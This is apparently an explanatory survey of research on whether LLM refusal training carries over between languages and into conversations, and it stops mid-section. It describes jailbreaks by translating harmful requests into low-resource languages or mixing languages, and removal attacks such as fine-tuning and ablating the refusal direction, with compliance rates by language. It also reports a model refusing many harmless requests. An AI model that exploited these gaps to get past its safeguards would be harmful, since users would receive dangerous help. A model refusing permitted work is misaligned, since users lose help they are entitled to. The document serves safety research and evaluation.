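# Whether AI safety training carries over between languages and between single prompts and conversations, and whether attacks that remove it do too

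## Refusal training and how its transfer is measured

Large language models generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. In refusal training, developers teach these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or defrauding a relative, and to answer harmless ones. Much of this training has used English and single exchanges, meaning one request followed by one reply. But people also use the models in many other languages and in long conversations, so it matters whether the training affects the models' behavior there. Transfer means that an effect produced in one setting also appears in another, where nobody trained or attacked the model. Harmful effects can transfer too, so an attack that stops a model refusing in English may also stop it refusing in Thai.

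### From web text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a fairly typical sequence.

Developers first pretrain a model by collecting a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and training the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. During pretraining, a model learns grammar and a great deal about the world, in every language with enough text in the data. It does not yet behave like an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions.

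In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests with good answers, until it answers requests by default. Preference training then refines the answers. Each training example contains a preferred and a rejected reply to the same request, and the training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Meta did several rounds of both.

Refusal training mostly consists of adding safety examples to the data for instruction tuning and preference training, rather than running a separate stage. Meta included harmful requests paired with safe replies. It also added what it calls borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that slightly resemble harmful ones, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Without these, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests. The right mixture depended on the model, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter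 version needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion one to reach comparable safety.

The training data can be very simple. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer in conversations, uses 400 harmful requests, each with a preferred safe reply and a rejected reply. The safe replies have a median length of 14 words. The set contains no conversations, so any improvement in conversations has to come from transfer.

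### Why refusal training covers less ground than pretraining

The drop in the number of languages from one training stage to the next is easiest to see in Apertus, a Swiss family of models whose developers published their training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that pretraining used text from 1,811 languages and all later training used text from 149. They made an unusual effort to include many languages, and about 40% of their pretraining data was in languages other than English. Meta's figures are lower. Its software sorted web documents into 176 languages, multilingual text made up 8% of the final pretraining mix, and Meta describes the finished models as able to answer questions in "at least eight" languages. Neither 149 nor eight is the number of languages with refusal data, which is only one part of the later training.

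Cost explains a good deal of this. A developer can collect pretraining text in Swahili by downloading it, but somebody has to write a harmful request in Swahili together with the right reply. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, list the obstacles:

- Native speakers willing to do such work are expensive and slow to recruit.
- Human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model, gives the best data but rarely reaches smaller languages at scale.
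- Machine translation carries over the English request without the local groups, events or slurs that would make it realistic.
- Language models that could write or translate the data often refuse to, because the content is harmful by design.

They get around the last obstacle by replacing the harmful phrases with neutral placeholders, translating the rest of the sentence, and then filling the placeholders with phrases in the target language.

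As a result, most safety datasets are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 datasets, or 78.5%, were exclusively in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that most methods were developed mainly for English and rely on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. A low-resource language has little digital text or few tools for training language models. Some studies define it as one that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which makes Swahili low-resource despite its many speakers.

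A dataset's advertised size can also overstate how much it contains for a particular language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets for their Hausa, Swahili and French content. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 20,000 examples across 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts, checked by a single person, for one small language. In one project that put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps, some of the Hausa material fell below the project's threshold for translation quality, while the Swahili material passed comfortably.

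Training examples for conversations take even more work to produce, because each needs several plausible turns and the number of directions a conversation can take grows with each turn. Onuoha and colleagues argue that multi-turn safety data reviewed by native speakers are the data least likely to exist for smaller languages. Meta, however, trained Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour after a long run of unsafe exchanges, and reports that this largely neutralised one known attack that uses such a run.

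*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named the general problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a request relies on one of those abilities, the model understands and answers it because nothing in its training prompts a refusal. In the paper's clearest example, GPT-4 answered requests written in an encoding that programmers use to turn data into plain characters, though it refused them in ordinary English. The paper also lists translation into other languages as an example.

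A successful attack does not prove the explanation given for it. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, the two main models they tested, and call their explanation of the encoding case plausible rather than established. They also describe a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its safety training. This can happen in ordinary English. Meta's evidence is more direct because Meta knew what its safety data contained. Its report states that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages, and adds that some languages benefited from transfer while others needed more data of their own. The size of the mismatch therefore seems to depend on the language.

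If a model barely handles a language, it neither refuses reliably nor answers well in it. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports less relevant replies in low-resource languages, and Meta's testers found that attacks in such languages often produced text too poor to be of much use to an attacker. On this account, the languages open to attack are those a model knows well enough to give useful help in, but not well enough to refuse reliably.

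### Four questions about transfer

Languages and conversations are two directions in which an effect can spread, and both protection and its removal can do the spreading. That gives four questions:

- Does refusal training in some languages protect a model in others?
- Does refusal training on single prompts protect a model in conversations?
- If an attack removes refusal in one language, does refusal disappear in other languages too?
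- If an attack removes refusal for single prompts, does refusal disappear in conversations too?

It is good for safety if refusal training carries over between languages or between single prompts and conversations, but bad if attacks that remove it also carry over in either way. The answers to these four questions may differ.

### Jailbreaks and removal attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, without changing the model. In Wei and colleagues' version, the attacker can reach the model only through a chat window. The attacker rewrites a request that the model would refuse, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original. Translation is one way to rewrite a request, so a harmful question that a model refuses in English but answers in Zulu is a jailbreak, even if the person asking simply speaks Zulu and isn't attempting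 an attack.

A removal attack changes the model itself so that it stops refusing in general. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds "input-space" attacks and "model tampering" attacks. An attacker can tamper with a model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, or with its internal activity, which is the numbers it computes afresh for each input. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights by training the model further on a small set of harmful questions and answers. An attack on the activity removes part of it, such as the refusal direction, a direction in the activity that separates harmful from harmless requests and largely controls refusal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division between weights and activity and tests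 21 models against nine forms of tampering.

Removal attacks need more access than a chat window gives. The developer must have published the weights or let customers train the model further, or somebody must have leaked the weights. The attacker then has to change the model only once, because the change affects every later request. To test whether a jailbreak transfers, researchers have to try the same trick again in a new setting, whereas after a removal attack in English they can send the model an ordinary harmful request in French, with no trick in it, and see whether it still refuses.

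Che and colleagues trained models to suppress hazardous biological knowledge, then attacked them both by tampering and with hostile inputs. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering tended to be more vulnerable to hostile inputs too.

### Three rates, and why they differ

Most experiments in this field report one of three figures. The violation rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged harmful. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answer is useful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, by a criterion that varies between studies. Neuwinger and colleagues count a success when the model complies unsafely, which makes their figure close to a violation rate. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer, regardless of its quality or accuracy.

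Suppose a tester sends a model ten harmful requests in a low-resource language. The model refuses four. It misreads one and writes about something else. Two replies address the request but are too garbled to help anyone, and three contain usable harmful instructions. The attack success rate below counts each on-topic answer as a success.

| Reply | Number | Counts as compliance | Counts as attack success | Counts as violation |
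|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | No | No | No |
| Answer on another subject | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| On-topic answer, too garbled to be harmful | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usable harmful answer | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Rate** | **10** | **60%** | **50%** | **30%** |

The same ten replies give 60%, 50% or 30%, depending on how they are counted. In English the middle rows would probably be nearly empty and the three figures almost equal. The figures diverge in languages that a model handles badly, which are also where researchers most want to know how much protection is left. A high compliance rate in those languages shows that refusal has failed, but not how much harm the answers could do.

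The attack success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. If a tester tries each request in five ways and counts the attack as successful when any of them works, the rate will be higher than the average over single attempts. A conversation has a similar effect because the model has to refuse at every turn.

A model that refuses everything also scores well on all three rates, so careful studies also measure how often models refuse harmless requests. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 0.5% or less on plain requests, both in English and in translation. But it also refused 31.8% of the harmless requests in one test set and 45.1% in the other. These refusal figures may be somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

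### How researchers test refusal in other languages

The most common design is to translate English test requests into other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests from existing English test sets and translated them with Google Translate into 13 languages, including German and Yoruba. This gave them 572 test requests in each language. They sent these to each model, translated the replies back into English, and used WildGuard, a language model trained for this purpose, to classify whether each reply refused or complied. They checked the translations by translating the requests back into English and comparing them with the originals.

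This design gives every language the same requests, so if a model refuses a question in French and answers it in Korean, the difference cannot come from one test set being harder than the other. It is also cheap, and the researchers don't need to read the languages they test. Its weak points are the translation and the judge. For instance, *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) notes that the judge may be more sensitive in some languages than in others.

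In this test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 2.3% in French and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so Yoruba is not safety-aligned for Llama-3.1-8B. High-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text, are not always safety-aligned either. Korean is high-resource, and the same model complied with 29.2% of the requests in it.

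Other teams had people check the machine translations. For XSafety, a test set in 10 languages, professionals proofread them twice. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), XSafety's makers then spot-checked a tenth of the translations, and more than 99% of those passed. In *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere describes testing its own model with machine-translated requests in nine languages, which annotators corrected and "naturalised". A language model judged the replies. Cohere translated the replies into English before judging for some languages but not others, depending on which had worked better in a trial.

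Proofreading improves the wording of a request but leaves its content as English-speaking authors conceived it. Meta's benchmarks use prompts by native speakers, supplemented with translations from English, and mix single-turn and multi-turn prompts. Because the requests differ between languages, the results are harder to compare. Neuwinger and colleagues try to make requests both comparable and locally relevant by keeping the sentence fixed and swapping in local names and events. However, a language model writes the requests, and people have checked only a sample of them, in 11 of the 60 languages.

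## Harmful requests translated from English into other languages

In October 2023, two research groups reported that GPT-4 refused almost every plainly harmful request in English but answered many more when the requests were translated into other languages. Both groups tested OpenAI's June 2023 version, which is now several generations old, so their figures are useful mainly as a baseline for later models.

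### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, started from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions in English. They put the instructions through Google Translate into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4 without any added jailbreak text, so the language was the only thing that changed. They translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand into those that engaged with the request, those that refused and those that were unclear. Their attack success rate is the share that engaged. These are the results for English and eight of the 12 languages:

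| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but the attack succeeded only about half as often in Hmong because two-thirds of the replies were unclear. In some unclear replies, GPT-4 repeated phrases or produced nonsense. In others, it named the language and translated the request into English, or misread a request for a hacking "script" as being about a stage play. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance would reverse the order, with a rate of 95% for Hmong and 83% for Zulu. Most later studies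 report compliance rates, so their figures for the languages that models handle worst probably include many unclear replies.

Other papers usually quote this study's figure of 79%, which is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). This is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four. For a person who speaks only one of them, the rate depends on the language and averages 35% across the four. The harmful answers were often coherent after translation, but less detailed than those GPT-4 gave to a well-known English jailbreak, which succeeded with 56% of the same instructions.

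Yong and colleagues could not say why GPT-4 failed to refuse, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the model learned these languages. They also did not determine whether the unclear replies came from mistranslated requests or from GPT-4's weakness in the languages.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a test set called MultiJail, made up of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. A second group of speakers checked a sample of the translations. Fifteen of the requests come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other 300 are opening lines from conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies out of an Anthropic model. The team machine-translated the replies to MultiJail into English, and GPT-4 then judged them. In a pilot study, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human judges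 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

Deng and colleagues report the share of unsafe replies, which is a violation rate. In English it was 0.63% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 0.95% for GPT-4. They grouped the other languages by their share of the Common Crawl web archive:

| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
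| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| Average of all nine | 10.19% | 5.96% |

The average rate of unsafe replies rises as language resources fall, but Bengali accounts for much of the rise for ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28.25% of the Bengali requests. Its average for the other low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, was about 8%, which is lower than its average for the medium-resource group.

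With machine translations instead of human ones, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses rose only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%, so poor translation explains little of the gap between these nine languages and English.

Most of the difference between the two studies' best-known results, 79% and about 6%, comes from the choice of languages and from the higher figure counting a request as a success if it worked in any of four languages. Both studies tested Bengali, and GPT-4 engaged with 13.3% of the requests in one and gave unsafe replies to 12.7% in the other, even though the requests, translators and judges were all different.

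### Three open models in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues sent their translated requests, some of which also came from AdvBench, to three smaller models that came out in 2024 with published weights: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. They measured compliance before any tampering, as a baseline for experiments on the refusal direction:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
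|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
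| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The models complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba than in any other language tested. Even Gemma, which refused nearly everything in English, complied with more than half of the Yoruba requests. Korean had the second-highest compliance rate for all three models and Japanese the third-highest, although the models come from different companies.

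Outside Yoruba, the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of language. Gemma complied less often in Korean than Qwen did in any language, including English. Llama refused about as well in French and Spanish as in English, so its protection extends almost fully to some other languages. Compliance rates alone can't show whether that protection transferred from English or came from French and Spanish safety data.

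Translation errors don't explain Llama's high compliance rate in Korean. When Wang and colleagues checked how close their translations were in meaning to the English originals, Korean scored 84 out of 100 and Arabic 85, yet Llama complied with 29.2% of the requests in Korean and 6.1% in Arabic. Thai scored lower than both and had a compliance rate of 10.0%. Translation errors may have raised the rate in Yoruba, which had the lowest score, 72. A model has no reason to refuse a request that has lost its harmful meaning in translation, but its harmless answer still counts as compliance.

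These figures also give a rough idea of what changed after 2023. GPT-4 failed to refuse 14% of Yong and colleagues' requests in Thai, 6% in Arabic and 4% in Chinese. Gemma's rates are lower in all three languages and Qwen's are higher. Llama's rate is lower only in Thai and is about the same in Arabic. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different judges and requests that only partly overlapped, and GPT-4 was probably a much larger model. Still, it gives no reason to think the gap between languages closed on its own as newer models came out.

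### How far language resources explain the order

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in the table. One language can't show whether other low-resource languages would give similar results. She therefore translated Wang and colleagues' requests into Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan) and Tajik, and tested a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B. The resource class below is a common rating of how much data exists for a language, from 0 (least) to 5 (most).

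| Language | Resource class | Native speakers | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

Compliance rises at every step down in resource class, but the number of speakers predicts it poorly. The model complied with two and a half times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in Belarusian, although Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers. Tajik has far more speakers than Bashkir but a slightly higher compliance rate. The Yoruba result therefore does not seem to be an anomaly, at least for Qwen models, and the model refused even less often in languages with less data than Yoruba.

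However, the sample covers only five languages and one model, and it can't separate the effect of resources from other differences between the languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and Qwen may use what it learned from Russian text to understand and refuse Belarusian requests. Tajik is similarly close to Farsi but is written in the Cyrillic alphabet rather than the Arabic one, which may make it harder for the model to draw on Farsi text. Nobody has tested these effects here, but either could produce part of the same order.

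The translations are also less certain. Ivanova is not a native speaker of any of the three added languages, so she checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident in the Bashkir ones. The 92.0% for Tajik is a compliance rate, so it doesn't mean the model gives useful harmful instructions nine times out of ten.

The link between resources and refusal is much weaker among languages with more data. Japanese has more digital text than Thai, yet Llama complied with two and a half times as many requests in Japanese. Qwen2.5-7B complied more often in Dutch than in Polish or Russian. A language's resource class reflects how much text and how many tools exist for it, not how many harmful requests with refusals a company put into a model's training data. That number may be what matters once a model understands the language reasonably well.

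The studies also classify languages differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource, while Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium-resource. Moving one language between groups can change a group's average considerably, as ChatGPT's results in Bengali show. Together, the studies show at most that models are usually poor at refusing harmful requests in languages with very little data, and that plentiful data doesn't guarantee they refuse well.

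### Prompts that mix languages

An attacker can mix languages within a prompt, much as multilingual people often switch languages within a sentence (code-switching). A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards in 67.23% of cases and GPT-4's in 40.34%. The rates varied with the structure of the prompt and with how distant the languages were from each other. The review does not give rates for the same requests in a single language, so these figures don't show how much the mixing contributed.

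Deng and colleagues' experiments allow a closer comparison because they placed a known English jailbreak text in front of harmful requests written either in English or in one of the nine other languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 28.25% of the English requests and to an average of 40.71% of the requests in other languages. For ChatGPT, the rates were 72.06% and 80.92%. With the jailbreak text added, whether the request was in a high-resource or a low-resource language no longer made much difference.

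The team then translated the jailbreak text too, so the whole prompt was in one non-English language. ChatGPT's average fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model did not understand the translated jailbreak text well enough to follow it. If so, a model's poor command of a language can protect it against complicated attacks while leaving it open to plain requests.

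Lemofouet and colleagues add that code-switching is ordinary speech in much of Africa. A weakness to mixed-language prompts would therefore affect people who aren't attempting an attack.

### A joint test by government institutes

The studies so far relied on machine translation, a language model as the judge, or both. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with much more human checking, run by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. It gives results for two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. Native speakers translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, and each institute had people read the replies in its own languages.

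The full set has 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, with some harmless prompts mixed in. The main measure is the acceptability rate, the share of replies that the annotators found both safe and relevant. An irrelevant reply can fail without being harmful, so the acceptability rate is not simply one minus the violation rate.

Averaged across the languages, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes do not disclose which model is which. Most languages, including Chinese and Japanese, scored somewhat below English, but all stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. The gap between English and Yoruba in Wang and colleagues' test was far larger. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference, since the institutes' set included Kiswahili (Swahili) and Telugu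 but nothing comparable to Bashkir or Tajik.

The averages don't show the larger gaps between kinds of harm. Jailbreak prompts gave the worst results overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of the replies to them were acceptable for at least one of the models. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category. On privacy, however, the English replies were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The annotators found no significant disadvantage in Cantonese compared with English, but the Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, not jailbreaks.

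In Cantonese, Malay, Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. The language model used as an automatic judge often judged these replies acceptable because of the warning. Its verdicts differed from human verdicts in 18.9% of the Japanese cases, 15.0% of the Telugu cases and 10.6% of the Chinese cases. Studies that rely only on automatic judges may therefore be less accurate in the languages where it is unclear whether safety training carries over.

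A second problem with automatic judges could push the results the other way. Vij and colleagues note that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct "no" because it would be impolite. A judge that reads an English translation could mistake a polite deflection for compliance. This might inflate the Korean and Japanese rates in Wang and colleagues' table, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the French rates there are low for two of the three models and Gemma's Korean rate is under 8%.

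The institutes ran each test once for most languages and had few annotators per language. They describe their findings as indicative. The exercise provides better evidence that human readers change the results than it does for an exact ranking of languages.

### What developers report for newer models

All the models above are now old or small compared with the leading commercial ones, for which results by language are much scarcer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the refusal tests by kind of harm, by whether the user is under 18 and by whether the model is chatting or carrying out a task, but its discussion of those tests does not compare languages. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of difficult requests that represent real conversations. Real conversations presumably include many languages, but a combined score can't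 show how the model does in any one of them.

Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests and refuses few harmless ones. Anthropic's earlier *Claude 4.1 System Card* specifies that its shortened round of tests used only English. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of the single requests that violated Anthropic's policies.

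A compliance rate combined across languages can hide a very large gap between them. Suppose a developer tested Gemma-2-9B with a set of harmful requests that were 99% English and 1% Yoruba. Using Wang and colleagues' rates, the model would comply with about 1.0% of all the requests, compared with 0.4% of those in English. A reader would see that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, but not that it complies with more than half of those in Yoruba. Astra and Claude Opus 5 may refuse very well in Yoruba, but combined results can't establish that.

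In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model, almost never complied with plain harmful requests translated from English, but it also refused many harmless ones. This suggests that developers can close most of the gap that Yong and colleagues found, at least for plain requests and with some loss of usefulness.

The result holds only for the kind of request the testers wrote. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test set translated from English is unlikely to include a question about those products.

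## Safety training in English tested in other languages

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of English training data, so some researchers train a model on English safety examples only and then test it in other languages. Two teams did this in 2024, and both included the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 in their tests. One found a large effect in 17 languages, while the other found very little effect outside English.

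### English training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models to avoid toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. Most of the models were base models, which continue a text and have had no training as assistants.

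For the test, the team used about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic continuations, either translated by professionals or written for a particular language. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored them. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over 17 languages:

| Model | Before training | After English-only training |
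|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues saved computing power by training only a small set of added weights, known as an adapter. When they trained the smaller BLOOM model the same way, it stayed more toxic than after full training.

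To find out why, the researchers examined neurons in mGPT. Each neuron they studied has an input side, which determines what text activates it, and an output side, which makes certain words more likely. Using English data, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, whose output side favoured toxic words and which were active when the model continued toxic prompts. Several of these favoured words with similar meanings in many languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. When the researchers artificially lowered the activity of all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. English-only training also reduced these neurons' activity in every language.

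The benefit was smaller in languages that mGPT represents less like English. The team measured this similarity by checking, for 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language, how often the model's internal representation of a sentence could be used to find its English counterpart. The more often this worked, the more toxicity fell after training (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Spanish, German and other languages closely related to English benefited most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least, and also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Perspective API doesn't support low-resource languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, so the experiment can't show whether the effect reaches them.

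The training made the models' text somewhat less natural. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, rose by 13% to 37%. Part of the rise may be unavoidable, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, and a polite continuation of an insult is less predictable than another insult. The larger models also used a narrower range of words. On tests of knowledge and reasoning in four languages, the larger BLOOM model's scores changed by less than one percentage point. One of those tests could hardly have shown a loss, because BLOOM scored only 27% to 29% on it before training, and guessing would give 25%.

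### English training in refusal

*The Language Barrier* describes the experiment with the opposite result. The researchers trained Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences between replies, and tested it with harmful requests in ten languages. They trained one version on the English data alone and another on the English data plus machine translations into the other nine languages.

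GPT-4 sorted the replies into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. The harmful rate in this study is the share of harmful replies among those that were either harmful or a refusal, so irrelevant replies don't count. The table gives the results for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good replies:

| Test language | Before training | English data only | Data in all ten languages |
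|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 43% | 52% |
| Chinese | 76% | 68% | 59% |
| Spanish | 79% | 73% | 54% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 68% | 60% |
| French | 70% | 76% | 62% |
| Average of five low-resource languages | 80.4% | 81.6% | 70.6% |

Safety training in English alone halved the rate of harmful responses in English. It lowered the average rate across Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French only from 75% to 71%, and the rate in French rose.

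These rates cover only the relevant replies, which were a minority. Before training, only 26% of the model's English replies were relevant, since a base model often just continues or repeats a request. Combining the harmful rate with the share of relevant replies gives the share of all replies that were refusals. That share rose from about 4% to 26% in English, but only from about 9% to 10% in the other four high-resource languages.

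Reinforcement learning gave a less one-sided result. This method uses a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and trains the first model to produce replies that score highly. With English data only, refusals rose to about 16% of all replies in English and 13% in the other four languages. Some of the effect transferred, but the training was also less effective in English.

The results for the low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu) are harder to interpret as a failure of transfer, because training in those languages barely worked either. After training on Kamba data, the model's harmful rate in Kamba was 75%, compared with 74% before. The multilingual reward model identified the better of two replies 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that poor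 machine translation may have contributed.

They suspect the problem comes from having too little pretraining text in low-resource languages. To test this, they gave the same refusal training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. ALMA's harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2. But its rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, so the comparison gives little support to an explanation specific to low-resource languages.

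Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 did better, with a harmful rate of 57.0% in the low-resource languages and 35.6% in the high-resource ones. More thorough safety training can apparently lower the rate in languages such as Hausa, but Meta has not disclosed which languages its safety data contained, so the improvement may not be transfer from English.

The effect on general ability depended on the training method. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning scored from 1 to 10, the model scored 4.78 before training. After training in ten languages, it scored 5.00 with an adapter and 4.34 with full training.

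### How both results can hold

Both teams trained Llama 2 and tested it in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, so neither the model nor the choice of languages can fully explain their disagreement. Li and colleagues attribute it to the task, citing earlier work in which English preference training carried over to other languages for summarizing text but made models worse at answering questions in those languages.

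The toxicity experiment trained a model to make toxic words less likely when it continues a text, which doesn't require it to judge what anyone wants or decide whether to help. The neurons that promote toxic words do so in many languages, so training on English data reduced their activity in Korean too, though by less.

Refusal also requires the model to recognize that a request is harmful, which is often hard to tell from the wording. For example, someone might politely ask for a letter that persuades an elderly relative to share her bank details. The model has to work out the purpose of the request, connect it with refusing, and write a refusal in the right language. Training in English may teach the model to do all of this for English requests but not for the same requests in Spanish.

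This explanation fits the neuron measurements in mGPT, but no one has tested it directly. The two experiments also differed in their data, training methods and measures of success. A clean test would be to train one model on both tasks with the same method and a similar amount of English data. Reinforcement learning transferred better in *The Language Barrier*, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the task.

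### Neurons that support refusal in several languages

If toxicity training transfers because languages share neurons, refusal training might transfer better if it targeted shared neurons. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried this in *Who Transfers Safety?* (February 2026) with newer chat models that already refuse most harmful requests in English.

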